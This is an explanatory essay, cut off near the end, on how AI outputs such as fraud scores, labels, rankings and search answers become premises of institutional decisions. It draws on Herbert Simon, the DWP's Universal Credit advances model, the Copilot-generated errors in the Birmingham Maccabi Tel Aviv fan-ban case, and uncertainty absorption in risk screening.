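# How AI outputs become premises of institutional and collective decisions

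## What it means for an AI output to be a premise of a decision

Courts, company boards, benefits offices and safety committees rarely check every claim their decisions depend on. They take some claims as given, such as a surveyor's valuation, an engineer's load limit or a police estimate of a crowd, and reason from them, along with their own aims and rules, to a decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply some of these claims. An AI output here means anything such a system produces that can be used in a decision, such as a score, label, ranking, summary, search answer or draft. When a body bases its reasoning on a claim that came from an AI system, the output has supplied a premise of its decision.

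Using an AI output as a premise of a decision is different from one person trusting a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) distinguishes trust, reliance and authority. Trust is an expectation about a system's competence and reliability. Reliance is people's use of its outputs. Authority is the decision rights and expectations of compliance that an organisation attaches to those outputs. An employee may have to follow a recommendation that she distrusts, and a committee's decision may rest on an output that none of its members would have relied on alone. Using an AI output as a premise also differs from a group pooling what its members know, since the claim can come from outside the group.

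### Simon's decision premises

The idea of a decision premise comes from Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. Simon also helped found the field of AI. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on the ties between AI and organisation theory, reports that he attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave the field its name.

In the last edition of his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, Simon (1997) compared a decision to a manufactured product assembled from components that specialised departments make. A firm considering a new product needs a design from its engineers, a market forecast from its marketing staff, a plan for financing the factory, and a list of likely patent problems from its lawyers. Decision premises are the "facts and values that enter into this decision-fabricating process". The people who approve the product may have produced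 none of these premises.

Simon (1978) explained why organisations work this way in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. People cannot know all the alternatives open to them or calculate all the consequences, so they divide the task among specialists and coordinate the results. Simon also recalled a puzzle from fieldwork in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The heads of the two agencies that jointly ran the city's playgrounds agreed on the programme's objectives but quarrelled every year over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. They arrived at different budgets because they started from different descriptions of the same playgrounds.

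An organisation can therefore steer a decision without ordering anyone to take it, by supplying some of the premises and leaving the official to reason from them. Simon thought this described an official's role better than comparing the official to an actor speaking set lines, because premises leave room for calculation and judgement. His account also applies wherever a premise comes from. He described decision-making as a process in which one member's outputs become another's inputs, and which draws on the organisation's databases and computer programs as well as its employees' memories.

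Simon divided premises into factual and value premises. In the passages collected in *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a factual premise concerns what is the case, "however conjectural", and a value premise concerns what ought to be, however certain. A prediction that turns out wrong was therefore still a factual premise. For a park foreman, budgets and unit costs are factual premises, while the required standards of cleanliness and appearance are value premises. In practice the two are mixed. Simon remarked that problems do not reach an administrator "carefully wrapped in bundles", with the values sorted from the facts, and this largely applies to software too.

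### From data to decision: a fraud score

In an invented case, a council panel of three officials decides on emergency payments for people whose first benefit payment has not arrived. Ms Reed applies for £400.

1. The data are Ms Reed's application and several years of earlier ones, each of which investigators marked as fraudulent or honest.
2. A model that has learned which features went with the "fraudulent" mark produces a score for Ms Reed of 0.31. This is the AI output. If the scores are well calibrated, about 31 of every 100 claims with this score are fraudulent and 69 are honest.
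3. The software compares 0.31 with a threshold of 0.25 and prints "high risk" on the cover sheet.
4. The panel takes it as given that the claim carries a high risk of fraud. This is its factual premise.
5. Council policy supplies a value premise: public money should not go out on a high-risk claim until somebody has checked the papers.
6. The panel holds the payment. This is the decision.

The score alone does not determine the decision. A council whose policy was that nobody in need should wait more than a day could accept the same factual premise, pay Ms Reed that afternoon and check her papers later. The meaning of the score also shifts slightly between the second step and the fourth. The model learned from applications that past investigators marked as fraud, so its score strictly measures how closely Ms Reed's application resembles those. If the investigators looked harder at some neighbourhoods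 than at others, the panel's premise reflects that imbalance.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real system much like this. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. According to the official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning classifier assesses the risk of these requests before the department pays. The legal magazine Counsel reports that the model scores each claimant and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. The DWP made 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. According to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff reviewed and refused around 7,000 high-risk requests that the model identified over three years, which directly saved less than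 £5 million.

### What each kind of output can supply

A fraud score is only one kind of output, and others enter a decision at different points.

| AI output | Example before the panel | Premise it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 for fraud | An estimate of how likely something is |
| Label | "High risk" | A claim that the case belongs to a class for which the council has a rule |
| Confidence value | "90% confident" | A claim about how far the panel can lean on another output |
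| Ranking | Applications in order of urgency | A claim about which cases deserve attention |
| Summary | Half a page on a 60-page file | A claim about what the file contains and, by omission, about what does not matter |
| Search answer | "Her employer closed in March" | An alleged fact about the world |
| Recommendation | "Refuse" | A proposed conclusion, with some weighing of values already inside it |
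| Draft | A refusal letter with reasons | Wording and reasons that the panel may adopt as its own |

One system can produce several of these at once, and they are easy to confuse. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for deciding when an organisation should hand a decision to an AI system. The framework separates the probabilities a system outputs, its recommendation and its reported confidence. It treats the probabilities as evidence about the situation, but does not treat confidence as a measure of trust. The panel needs to ask a different question about each kind of output: what the estimate "probably honest" is based on, whose priorities the advice to "pay" reflects, and whether claims rated "90% confident" have turned out right nine times in ten.

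Search answers need scrutiny too, as AI-generated claims that came before a safety committee in Birmingham show. They look like the most harmless kind of AI output because they resemble ordinary facts that anyone could look up.

Rankings have their largest effect on cases that are never discussed. Suppose 400 people apply to the panel for hardship grants, a model ranks the applications by need, and the panel has time to read 40. The applicant ranked 41st gets no grant, though the panel never considered that application. The panel has relied on the premise that the top 40 are the ones worth reading, which nobody has to state. Simon wrote in 1997 that information had become plentiful and human time to attend to it had become scarce. When people can't read everything, something has to choose what they read, and that choice settles part of the decision.

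An algorithm can select cases even where officials examine each one themselves. The campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating a DWP fraud algorithm. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that a human caseworker reviews every case, that caseworkers do not see the risk score, and that Foxglove could not prove that the algorithm makes any decision about a claim. Hiding the score prevents it from influencing how caseworkers judge a case, but does not change how the case was selected for them to review.

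That distinction matters when reading official statements. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Because of the word "directly", the reply is compatible with a model flagging requests for staff, who then refuse them or pass them on. If only direct referrals count, there would be no AI referrals to report.

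Proposing the options has a similar effect to ranking the cases. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a study of commercial language models as advisers to management, borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal right to decide.

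### Operative premises

A file may hold dozens of AI outputs, most of which make no difference to the decision. As a working definition, an *operative premise* is a claim that a deciding body relies on without working it out again. The term is not established in organisation theory or philosophy, and someone with other purposes could reasonably define it differently.

The definition draws on Simon's account of authority, in which a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour without independently examining its merits. Simon added that authority can also run upwards and sideways. For example, an executive who adopts a secretary's recommendation about file cabinets without re-examining it has accepted the secretary's authority. Whether software can have authority in any full sense is disputed, but the definition takes from Simon only the idea of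 adopting a conclusion without re-examining it.

A panel can rely on a premise "without working it out again" and still have good reason to trust it. The panel may have tested the model on last year's claims and found its scores sound, in which case the premise is operative and well founded. The premise need not be true, and the members need not believe it, since a group can accept a premise as a basis for reasoning and acting while some of its members privately doubt it. The premise also need not match the output exactly. "High risk" leaves out the 69 honest claimants in every hundred, a loss that Simon and James March called uncertainty absorption.

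An AI output is not an operative premise when it is merely available, as when the score sits in a tab that nobody opens. It is also not one when the panel weighs it as advice. The panel might read the 0.31, ring Ms Reed's employer, go through her bank statements and form its own estimate, which the score influences only in part. But a panel that weighs one output may still accept another unchecked. It might argue for an hour over a recommendation to refuse while taking for granted, from the AI summary beneath it, that the claimant missed two appointments. The missed appointments are then an operative premise of its decision.

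Sometimes the stated reason for a decision is added after the decision has been made. A panel might refuse a claim because a member remembers the claimant from a previous dispute, and a clerk might then add the risk score to the letter because it reads better. *Making Choices Rational* contrasts Simon with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom an organisation can construct a decision's rationality in retrospect, citing criteria that legitimise the choice but did not produce it. This plausibly describes some decisions, even if not most.

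Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates forming a judgement (working out what is happening, what matters and what to do) from the decision itself, the act of authorising that commits the organisation. If the software stops Ms Reed's payment with no official involved, its output replaces the panel's decision. If the software recommends a refusal and the panel accepts it without scrutiny, the panel has still decided, relying on little more than the premise that the recommendation is sound.

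Hill also describes how a body can lose track of its own premises. One model produces a forecast, another turns it into a narrative, analysts pick the supporting evidence, and an executive committee approves the spending. Each contributor shapes a different premise, but the committee may receive only the final synthesis. If so, members who are asked what they relied on will answer honestly but incompletely, so tests that don't depend on their recollection are useful.

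### Three tests, and where they disagree

The *counterfactual test* asks whether the decision would have differed without the output. It requires a stated alternative to the output, which people often leave out. Without a score, Ms Reed's claim might have been approved without checks, gone to an officer acting on a hunch, or gone through a full manual check that would have delayed the payment anyway. The DWP's savings figure depends on this comparison, because the money counts as saved by the model only if the department would otherwise have paid the requests that staff refused.

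Under the *citation test*, a claim is a premise of a decision if the body gives it among its reasons. This test is the easiest to apply, since it requires reading only the minutes or the decision letter. It also gives wrong results most easily, as the example of the clerk with the risk score shows.

The *default test* is whether the claim stands unless somebody disproves it. Yasseri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends how to share out work. Under one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations, and a manager decides whether to adopt them. Under another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and an employee who wants to depart from one must justify it. The system's abilities are the same in both, but only the second arrangement lets its output stand until somebody makes a case against it.

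The person who has to make that case may be outside the organisation. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that some British councils use risk scores to decide how much evidence to demand from people who claim benefits. An official might ask a claimant with a low score only for copies of documents, while a higher score can mean originals, follow-up calls and home visits. The council has made some claimants prove more than others because of their scores, without concluding that they are dishonest.

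Often the three tests agree. They come apart in cases like these, all invented:

- **The forged payslip.** The panel refuses a claim and cites a fraud score of 0.80, which under its rules stands unless the claimant rebuts it. The file also holds a letter from the employer confirming that the payslip is a forgery, and that letter would have been enough. The citation and default tests give a yes. The counterfactual test gives a no, although the panel did in fact reason from the score.
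- **The unread application.** The person at number 41 in the ranking would have received a grant had the panel read the form. The counterfactual test gives a yes, and so does the default test, since the order stood and nobody was in a position to dispute it. No minute or letter mentions the ranking, so the citation test gives a no.
- **The useful hint.** A score of 0.60 prompts one member to reread a bank statement, where she finds an undeclared account. The panel verifies the account and refuses the claim on that ground alone. Without the score she would not have looked, so the counterfactual test gives a yes. The other two give a no.

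In the forged payslip case, suppose an officer wrote to the employer only because the score was high. Removing the score then also removes the letter, which changes the result of the counterfactual test. Whoever applies the test has to choose how far back to trace the consequences.

Of the three, the default test comes closest to the definition, because it checks whether the claim went forward without fresh work. It is not enough by itself, since a council might have a rule that scores hold unless rebutted, and a panel might then decide a case on residence without considering fraud. There must also be some sign that the claim played a part in the decision, which either of the other tests can provide. By this combined standard, the forged payslip and the unread application both involve operative premises. The useful hint does not, because the panel used the score only as a lead and based its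 decision on an account it had verified for itself.

### A value judgement inside a threshold

The panel treats "high risk" on Ms Reed's cover sheet as a factual premise, but the label depends partly on a choice. The score of 0.31 counts as high only because somebody set the threshold at 0.25.

The choice has a meaning that a little arithmetic brings out. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *L* the harm of paying a fraudulent claim and *D* the harm of delaying an honest one. Suppose that holding a payment always catches the fraud. Paying then carries an expected harm of *pL*, and holding carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*D*. Holding is the better course when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which comes to the same thing as

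*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Setting it at 0.25 treats *D* as one third of *L*, so leaving three honest people waiting counts as much as making one fraudulent payment. With the same model, data and score, someone who thought the two harms equally bad would set the threshold at 0.5, and Ms Reed would get her £400. Someone who thought leaving a family without food was three times as bad as losing the money would set it at 0.75.

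So the words "high risk" carry two premises. One is the factual estimate of 0.31, and the other is a judgement about how much an honest claimant's wait matters. The tests give odd results for the judgement. It made the difference between holding the claim and paying it, and it stood because nobody on the panel knew it was there to challenge. The letter to Ms Reed cites her risk level but not how her hardship was weighed against the council's losses. A contractor's data team may have set that weighting, thinking it was a technical detail, and a panel with a view on it has no occasion to express it.

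A council can at least ask about a threshold and change it, because it is a single number. In a language model, the weighing is harder to locate. Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards chosen values such as safety and honesty. Park gave the models 20 management scenarios with two options each, and tasks that involved ranking the interests of different stakeholders. The aligned Llama was substantially less able than the earlier version to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reason to, and alignment had shifted the priorities implied by its rankings instead of evening them out. The Llama comparison is the strong part of the evidence because it isolates the effect of the training. For the commercial models, Park could only infer a constraint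 from their rigidity, and scenarios cannot show what a real board would do with the advice. But if the finding holds in use, an organisation that takes such a recommendation as a premise also adopts priorities set by the vendor, and Park argues that rewording the prompt can change the model's behaviour only within limits the vendor controls.

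## A test case: AI-generated claims before a Birmingham safety committee

On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played a Europa League match against Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters. Three weeks earlier a local committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had advised Villa not to give them tickets, as West Midlands Police had recommended. It later came out that some of what the police told the group came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool that can search the web and write an answer.

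Two official inquiries reviewed recordings of the group's meetings, so we can apply the counterfactual, citation and default tests to firmer evidence than people's memories. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, set out preliminary findings from one inquiry in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary. The Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, reported on the other in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

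As the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons in January 2026, Birmingham City Council took the decision on the group's advice, and the group acted on the police's recommendation. There are therefore at least two sets of premises to examine. The police based their recommendation on what they believed about the fans, and the group based its advice on that recommendation. A claim from Copilot could have influenced the police without ever coming up in the group.

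### How the police came to favour a ban

British police manage large events through a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders, who each handle one part. The gold and silver commanders for this match at first planned on the assumption that Maccabi's supporters would come. In early September the force received high-confidence intelligence of tension in Birmingham, including a call among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match.

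On 1 October an officer held a video call with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded it. The officer wrote an email from his handwritten notes and threw the notes away, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. Both parties to the call agree on one remark, that the Dutch police would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch later told the Home Affairs Committee that they had meant the disorder on both sides, not just the conduct of the Maccabi fans.

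After the call, and after reading several official Dutch reports, the force turned against admitting away supporters. The MPs, drawing on a review by the national football policing unit, identify the force's assessment of Amsterdam as the "tipping point". There had been disorder in Amsterdam, and the Dutch accounts the MPs compared broadly agree that some Maccabi supporters caused trouble first and that some local people then responded with antisemitic violence.

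### 7 to 10 October: the group asks for reasons

The silver commander briefed the group orally on 7 October. Cooke listened to the recording and judged the briefing not materially inaccurate, apart from another officer's remark about how many Palestinian flags had been burned in Amsterdam. Neither inquiry traces anything in the briefing to AI, so AI outputs meet none of the three tests at this date.

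The briefing did contain a doubtful claim of the kind people make without AI. Officers said that probably every community in Birmingham, including Jewish groups, had raised concerns. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force had not consulted local Jewish representatives. The force had spoken to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, whose representative had warned that he did not speak for the local community. Nobody in the group seems to have questioned the claim, and the police repeated it in writing on 24 October.

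On 8 October the gold commander wrote to the group's chair recommending a review of whether away supporters should attend. The chair replied the next day that there had been "challenge" to the proposal, and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for the police's preference for no away fans. No AI output had yet reached the group, as far as the inquiries show, and the group was not yet accepting the police's view by default. The exchange also shows that the police already preferred a ban by 9 October.

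The gold commander wrote back on 10 October that 2,000 Dutch police had deployed, that people "were thrown into the river", that the disorder was well organised and aimed at Muslim communities, and that Maccabi fans had set fire to Palestinian flags. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the questionable information in this letter came from an AI search, but the committee does not identify which claims. The figure of 2,000 officers probably did not come from Copilot, because the force's own records show that the Dutch commanders had given it a figure of about 2,000.

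This is the earliest point at which the inquiries place AI-generated material in front of the group's chair. The police's use of the claims meets the citation test, because the commander offered them as his reasons. It also meets the default test, because the police passed the claims on without even what the MPs call basic due diligence. The counterfactual test is harder to satisfy, because the commander was defending a preference the force had already expressed, and a justification given after a view is weak evidence of what produced it. The tests cannot yet be applied to the group, which did not make a decision until the following week.

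### 16 October: the advice

Aston Villa asked the group to hold its next meeting earlier, and the group met on 16 October. Different officers briefed the group. They described disorder around other Israeli teams' matches in Europe and again raised the concerns of local people. The group confirmed its advice to allocate no tickets to away fans, and the chair wrote to the club the same day.

Cooke compared the recording with the letter of 10 October and found that the officers had not repeated the letter's inaccuracies or its one-sided account of Amsterdam. The recording also shows that the advice rested on a range of factors, including the fans' behaviour, which was significant. The AI-generated claims therefore fail the citation test, at least judging by what people said in the room. But the chair had received the letter and may have had it in mind.

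On 16 October the group adopted the police's recommendation by default, without working out for itself whether a smaller allocation, or separate transport and holding areas for the visitors, would have been safe enough. Under the working definition, the group's operative premise was something like "the police judge that the match is safe only without away supporters". Any AI output came in earlier, in the assessment that led the police to that judgement.

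Cooke still faulted the police. He took it for granted that both senior commanders had the false claims in mind as they settled on a recommendation. This inference is stronger for some errors than for others. The gold commander had signed the letter of 10 October, so he plainly knew its contents by the 16th. The silver commander wrote the later report after the advice had gone out, so an error in it does not prove that anybody believed the error a week earlier.

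### 24 October: the written report

The advice caused an outcry. The Prime Minister called it the wrong decision, and the government pressed the council and the police to consider other options. The chair asked the police for a written report setting out the information behind their risk assessment, told them it should be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and said the group would rely on it when it reconsidered the issue. The silver commander prepared the report for a meeting on 24 October, and the most senior level of the force approved it.

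It contained far more detail than the oral briefings, and much of that detail was wrong. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies, and the Home Affairs Committee added some information about where they came from.

| Claim in the report | What the inspectors found | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place | A Copilot search |
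| 5,000 police deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch police gave inspectors a figure of 1,200; the force's own records had 2,000 | Perhaps a mix-up with a match in Paris, for which the Dutch say they mentioned 5,000; the chief constable called it a "professional assumption" |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | Wrongly stated as fact | Several sources run together |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals; there was no significant disorder outside the city centre | Not established |
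| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags | Not established |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver | Not established |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group | Not established |
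| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Not established |

The inspectors traced only the West Ham match to AI. A month later, the MPs reported seeing confidential evidence that some key claims about the Amsterdam disorder also began with a query to Copilot, and they described the false claims about the fans' behaviour in this report as partly AI-generated. Their finding deserves weight, but because the evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot check it or use it to tell which errors in the lower rows of the table came from AI. Two of the other errors have human explanations. The figure for Dutch police rose from 2,000 to 5,000 in the two weeks between the gold commander's letter and the silver commander's report, most likely because somebody misheard or misremembered a video call.

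The default test is most clearly met here. Not all of the material had passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, so the normal checks did not happen. The report as a whole meets the citation test, because the chair had said the group would rely on it. The case is weak for the West Ham match alone, because a committee that relies on a long document does not rely equally on every sentence, and the sentence about the match alleges no disorder. The Amsterdam claims bore directly on whether the fans were dangerous, and officers also quoted inaccurate material from Copilot aloud at the meeting. If any AI output served as an operative premise of the group, it was probably one of these.

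The result of the counterfactual test depends on whether the group was still open to changing its advice. It had advised a ban eight days earlier, without the report. If it had already made up its mind, deleting every AI-generated line would have changed nothing. If it was genuinely reconsidering, an accurate account of Amsterdam might have led to a smaller allocation or a separate enclosure, and the false claims helped keep the ban in place.

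### What the police told Parliament

For six weeks the force gave wrong explanations of where the West Ham match had come from. On 1 December 2025 its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. He returned on 6 January with a note on the subject and said the force had now found the source. He told the MPs that the match came from a Google search and that the police did not use AI. He had also told the inspectors that nobody used AI tools to prepare the report. Another interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a plausible falsehood that a language model generates.

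Guildford corrected the record in a letter of 12 January. He apologised and wrote that his earlier answers had reflected an honest belief based on the advice he had received. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first disclosed it to him or to the assistant chief constable. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs had asked him about AI five weeks before that. The MPs attributed his failure to find out to "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

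The episode is relevant to the tests as well as to his reputation. The citation test relies on a body being able to list its reasons. Here, MPs were questioning the police force and it had a specific error to trace, yet it took six weeks to tell them correctly where one sentence had come from.

### Whether AI caused the ban

Much of the press reported the correction as an admission about the ban itself. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* put the error "behind" the decision. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* reported that Guildford had admitted the force made a major policing decision as a result of using Copilot. But in the passage of his letter that Computing quotes, he was explaining how the non-existent match came to be mentioned in a sentence of a report, not how the force reached its decision.

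The group advised the ban on 16 October, but the West Ham match appeared in the written report for the meeting of 24 October, so it cannot have influenced the original advice. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police conduct watchdog, described the 24 October briefing as the one that "underpinned" the ban. That could be true of the decision to keep the ban, but not of the original advice.

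Copilot may still have influenced the decision indirectly, by giving somebody in the force a false picture of Amsterdam that affected the commanders' assessment and led to the recommendation the group adopted. In support of this, Amsterdam was the tipping point, some of the claims about it came from AI, and Cooke thought the errors were in the commanders' minds. But the Dutch had told the force they never wanted Maccabi back, the disorder in Amsterdam and the threats in Birmingham were real, and the force already preferred a ban the day before it sent the first document known to contain AI-generated claims. It had also dealt with serious disorder by Legia Warsaw supporters in 2023 and did not want a repeat. These reasons would probably have been enough for a cautious police force to recommend a ban, though nobody has shown that they would.

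AI may have made more difference to how hard the police pushed for a ban. In Cooke's view, they argued so emphatically that the group's members had "little or no option" but to accept that a ban was the only way to protect the public. Commanders who believed that hundreds of fans had hunted Muslims and thrown bystanders into a river would argue with more conviction than commanders who had read about a few ugly incidents. A group that relies on the police's confidence is affected by whatever raised it, including claims the group never hears. The counterfactual test misses this influence because it is a yes-or-no question about the outcome.

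AI-generated falsehoods entered the police's case, reached the chair by 10 October and the group by 24 October, and passed every check that should have stopped them. The evidence does not show whether the group would have advised differently without them, so it supports a narrower claim than the headlines made. It seems more likely that the group would have given the same advice.

### Why the claims went unchallenged

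The Home Affairs Committee thought it understandable that the group did not want to second-guess a partner organisation in its area of expertise. A safety group exists to collect expert advice, and the police are its experts on disorder. But the MPs also pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record, so any member could have read the Dutch findings. The MPs thought the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. They also thought such groups lack the means to test police evidence or weigh political consequences beyond safety.

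Cooke paid more attention to the pressure from the police. More officers than usual attended the meetings, and they were more senior than usual. There was also pressure from some councillors in the group who had campaigned against the match. At the first meeting, one of them described some Maccabi fans as "thugs". The MPs could not determine whether politics had decided the matter.

The chair asked the police for a better rationale on 9 October and for a full written report after the 16th. Both times the police replied with a longer and less accurate case, and the AI-generated claims reached the group in these replies. A committee can test a premise by looking for evidence against it or by asking its author for more support, and the chair did only the second. The MPs complained that this gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence".

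Cooke found that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and credit whatever fits what one already expects. The pattern of errors supports this finding. All seven listed errors about Amsterdam made the disorder or the visiting fans look worse, whereas carelessness alone would probably have produced a few mistakes in the other direction. The claim about the river described a Maccabi supporter who had ended up in the water as an attacker, although the force had assessed Dutch reports that contained the correct version. The force also consulted only the Dutch police, not forces elsewhere that had handled Maccabi's more recent European matches. Cooke found no sign that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced any individual officer.

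This finding reduces the software's share of the blame. Copilot produced at least one falsehood, but people chose what to ask it and accepted its answers without checking because they agreed with a view those people already held. If a search result had described the Amsterdam fans as well behaved, somebody would presumably have checked it.

### Rules on declaring and checking AI material

The IOPC opened its investigation in January 2026. On 26 August it announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member, and that Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member might have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC had yet to decide whether anyone had a case to answer.

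The inspectorate published its full report in September 2026, under a new chief inspector, Michelle Skeer. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 further recommendations. It recommended that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, extend its guidance on managing intelligence to AI, and that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI's help. It also recommended that the UK Resilience Academy publish new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026. Under that guidance, members and event organisers would declare any use of AI tools and always have a person verify AI-generated material. West Midlands Police has already barred AI from similar intelligence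 work.

Verification would have caught the West Ham match, since a list of Maccabi's fixtures was enough to disprove it. Declaration is a weaker safeguard here. The person who ran the search was not authorised to use Copilot and so had a reason to keep quiet, and a declaration helps the group only if every officer who copies the claim into a new document also copies the declaration. A rule that covers only AI outputs may also be too narrow. It would not have caught the claims about the 5,000 officers and the 200 soldiers, which were just as false. In February, the Home Affairs Committee had made a broader request, asking the government to consider how much challenge safety groups should have the resources to provide, whatever the source of a claim.

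## How an uncertain inference becomes a stated fact

A committee that reads "high risk" on a cover sheet seldom sees the records, the model or the probability behind the words. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958). It happens when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then communicate "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). In March and Simon's example, staff turn a pile of survey questionnaires into a few tables, and everyone else in the organisation works from the percentages in those tables without seeing the half-finished answers or the question that many people misunderstood.

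Organisations need this, because if every reader had to go back to the questionnaires, nobody would have time to act on them. But March and Simon also saw that it limits how far the recipient can check a message. He can see whether it is consistent with itself and with other messages. Beyond that he has to "repose his confidence in the editing process", and judge the message by what he knows of its source and the source's biases.

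They added that people often use uncertainty absorption, knowingly or not, as "a technique for acquiring and exercising power". For example, suppose an engineer tells a council that a bridge is "unsafe". The council will almost certainly close it. If she had instead reported a 4% chance of failure within ten years, the council would have had to decide how much risk to accept. By reporting only that the bridge is "unsafe", she made that decision for the council, much as whoever set the fraud threshold did for Ms Reed's panel.

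### One family in a thousand

Suppose a council's children's services department works with 1,000 families, and in 50 of them a child is at risk of serious harm. A screening tool correctly flags 40 of those 50 families (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%). Of the 135 families it flags, 40, or about 30%, have a child at risk.

The flag is useful. Before the tool ran, any one family had a 5% chance of being at risk. A flagged family has a 30% chance, and an unflagged family has about a 1% chance (10 of 865). Still, 95 of the 135 flagged families are not at risk.

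One of the 135 is the Doyle family, whose score is 0.22. The tool's threshold is 0.10.

| Stage | Wording | What the next reader no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.22 | The family's records, and how the model weighed them |
| Threshold label | "High risk" | The score, and how the threshold was chosen |
| Analyst's note | "Tool rates family high risk. School reports poor attendance." | The share of flagged families who are at risk |
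| Committee paper | "The Doyle family is at high risk. Attendance is poor." | The fact that the rating came from a tool |
| Minutes | "The committee noted the high risk to the children and agreed to act." | Any sign that the risk was an inference |

Nobody in this chain has lied, and each writer has shortened the text about as much as a sensible colleague would. But "high risk" can mean either that a family's risk is high compared with other families' or that harm is likely. The Doyles' risk is high only in the first sense, because it is more than four times the average but well under one half, so the children are probably safe. The tool's designers meant the first sense, but someone who reads only the minutes will probably assume the second. By then the secretary may have written the same two words about all 135 families.

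Someone who knows how accurate the tool is can still misread a "high risk" label. A committee member who remembers that the tool "catches 80%" may conclude that 80% of flagged families are at risk, when the true figure is 30%. That figure also depends on how common risk is in the district. If only 10 families in 1,000 were at risk, the same tool would flag 8 of them and 99 of the others, so only about 7% of flagged families would be at risk.

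Dropping the source of a claim also lets readers count the same evidence twice. Before any flag, the odds that a family is at risk are 1 to 19. A flag is eight times as common among families at risk as among the rest (80% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 8 to 19, which is again about 30%. Suppose a school nurse, who has learned nothing about the Doyles except that the tool flagged them, writes that she too is worried about them. If a member mistakes the rating and the nurse's worry for two independent warnings of equal strength, he multiplies by eight twice and gets odds of 64 to 19, or 77%.

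How much this matters depends on what the committee is deciding. By the formula used for Ms Reed's benefit claim, a threshold of 0.10 treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless intervention. That could be reasonable if the intervention is a visit from a support worker, and a committee that only arranges visits loses little by never seeing the Doyles' 0.22. But if the committee is deciding whether to seek the children's removal, and thinks a needless removal is as bad as leaving a child in danger, its threshold should be 0.50, which is far above the Doyles' score. In that case the committee is using a label that was set for a less serious decision, and nothing in its papers shows the difference.

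### When nobody can explain the inference

In March and Simon's example, somebody in the organisation could explain how the tables were made. Hansen and Borch studied firms where that is no longer true. Their team interviewed 182 people in finance between late 2017 and late 2020, and their study focuses on 45 who used machine learning for investment, trading or risk management.

One large European bank settles and finances its clients' trades, so it could lose money if a client's trading program goes wrong. The local exchange alone handles four million transactions a day, far more than anyone could read, so the bank's risk team built a neural network to detect trading that differs from a client's past pattern. The network reduces the bank's uncertainty about its clients. When it flags unusual trading, staff call the client to check whether their strategy has changed.

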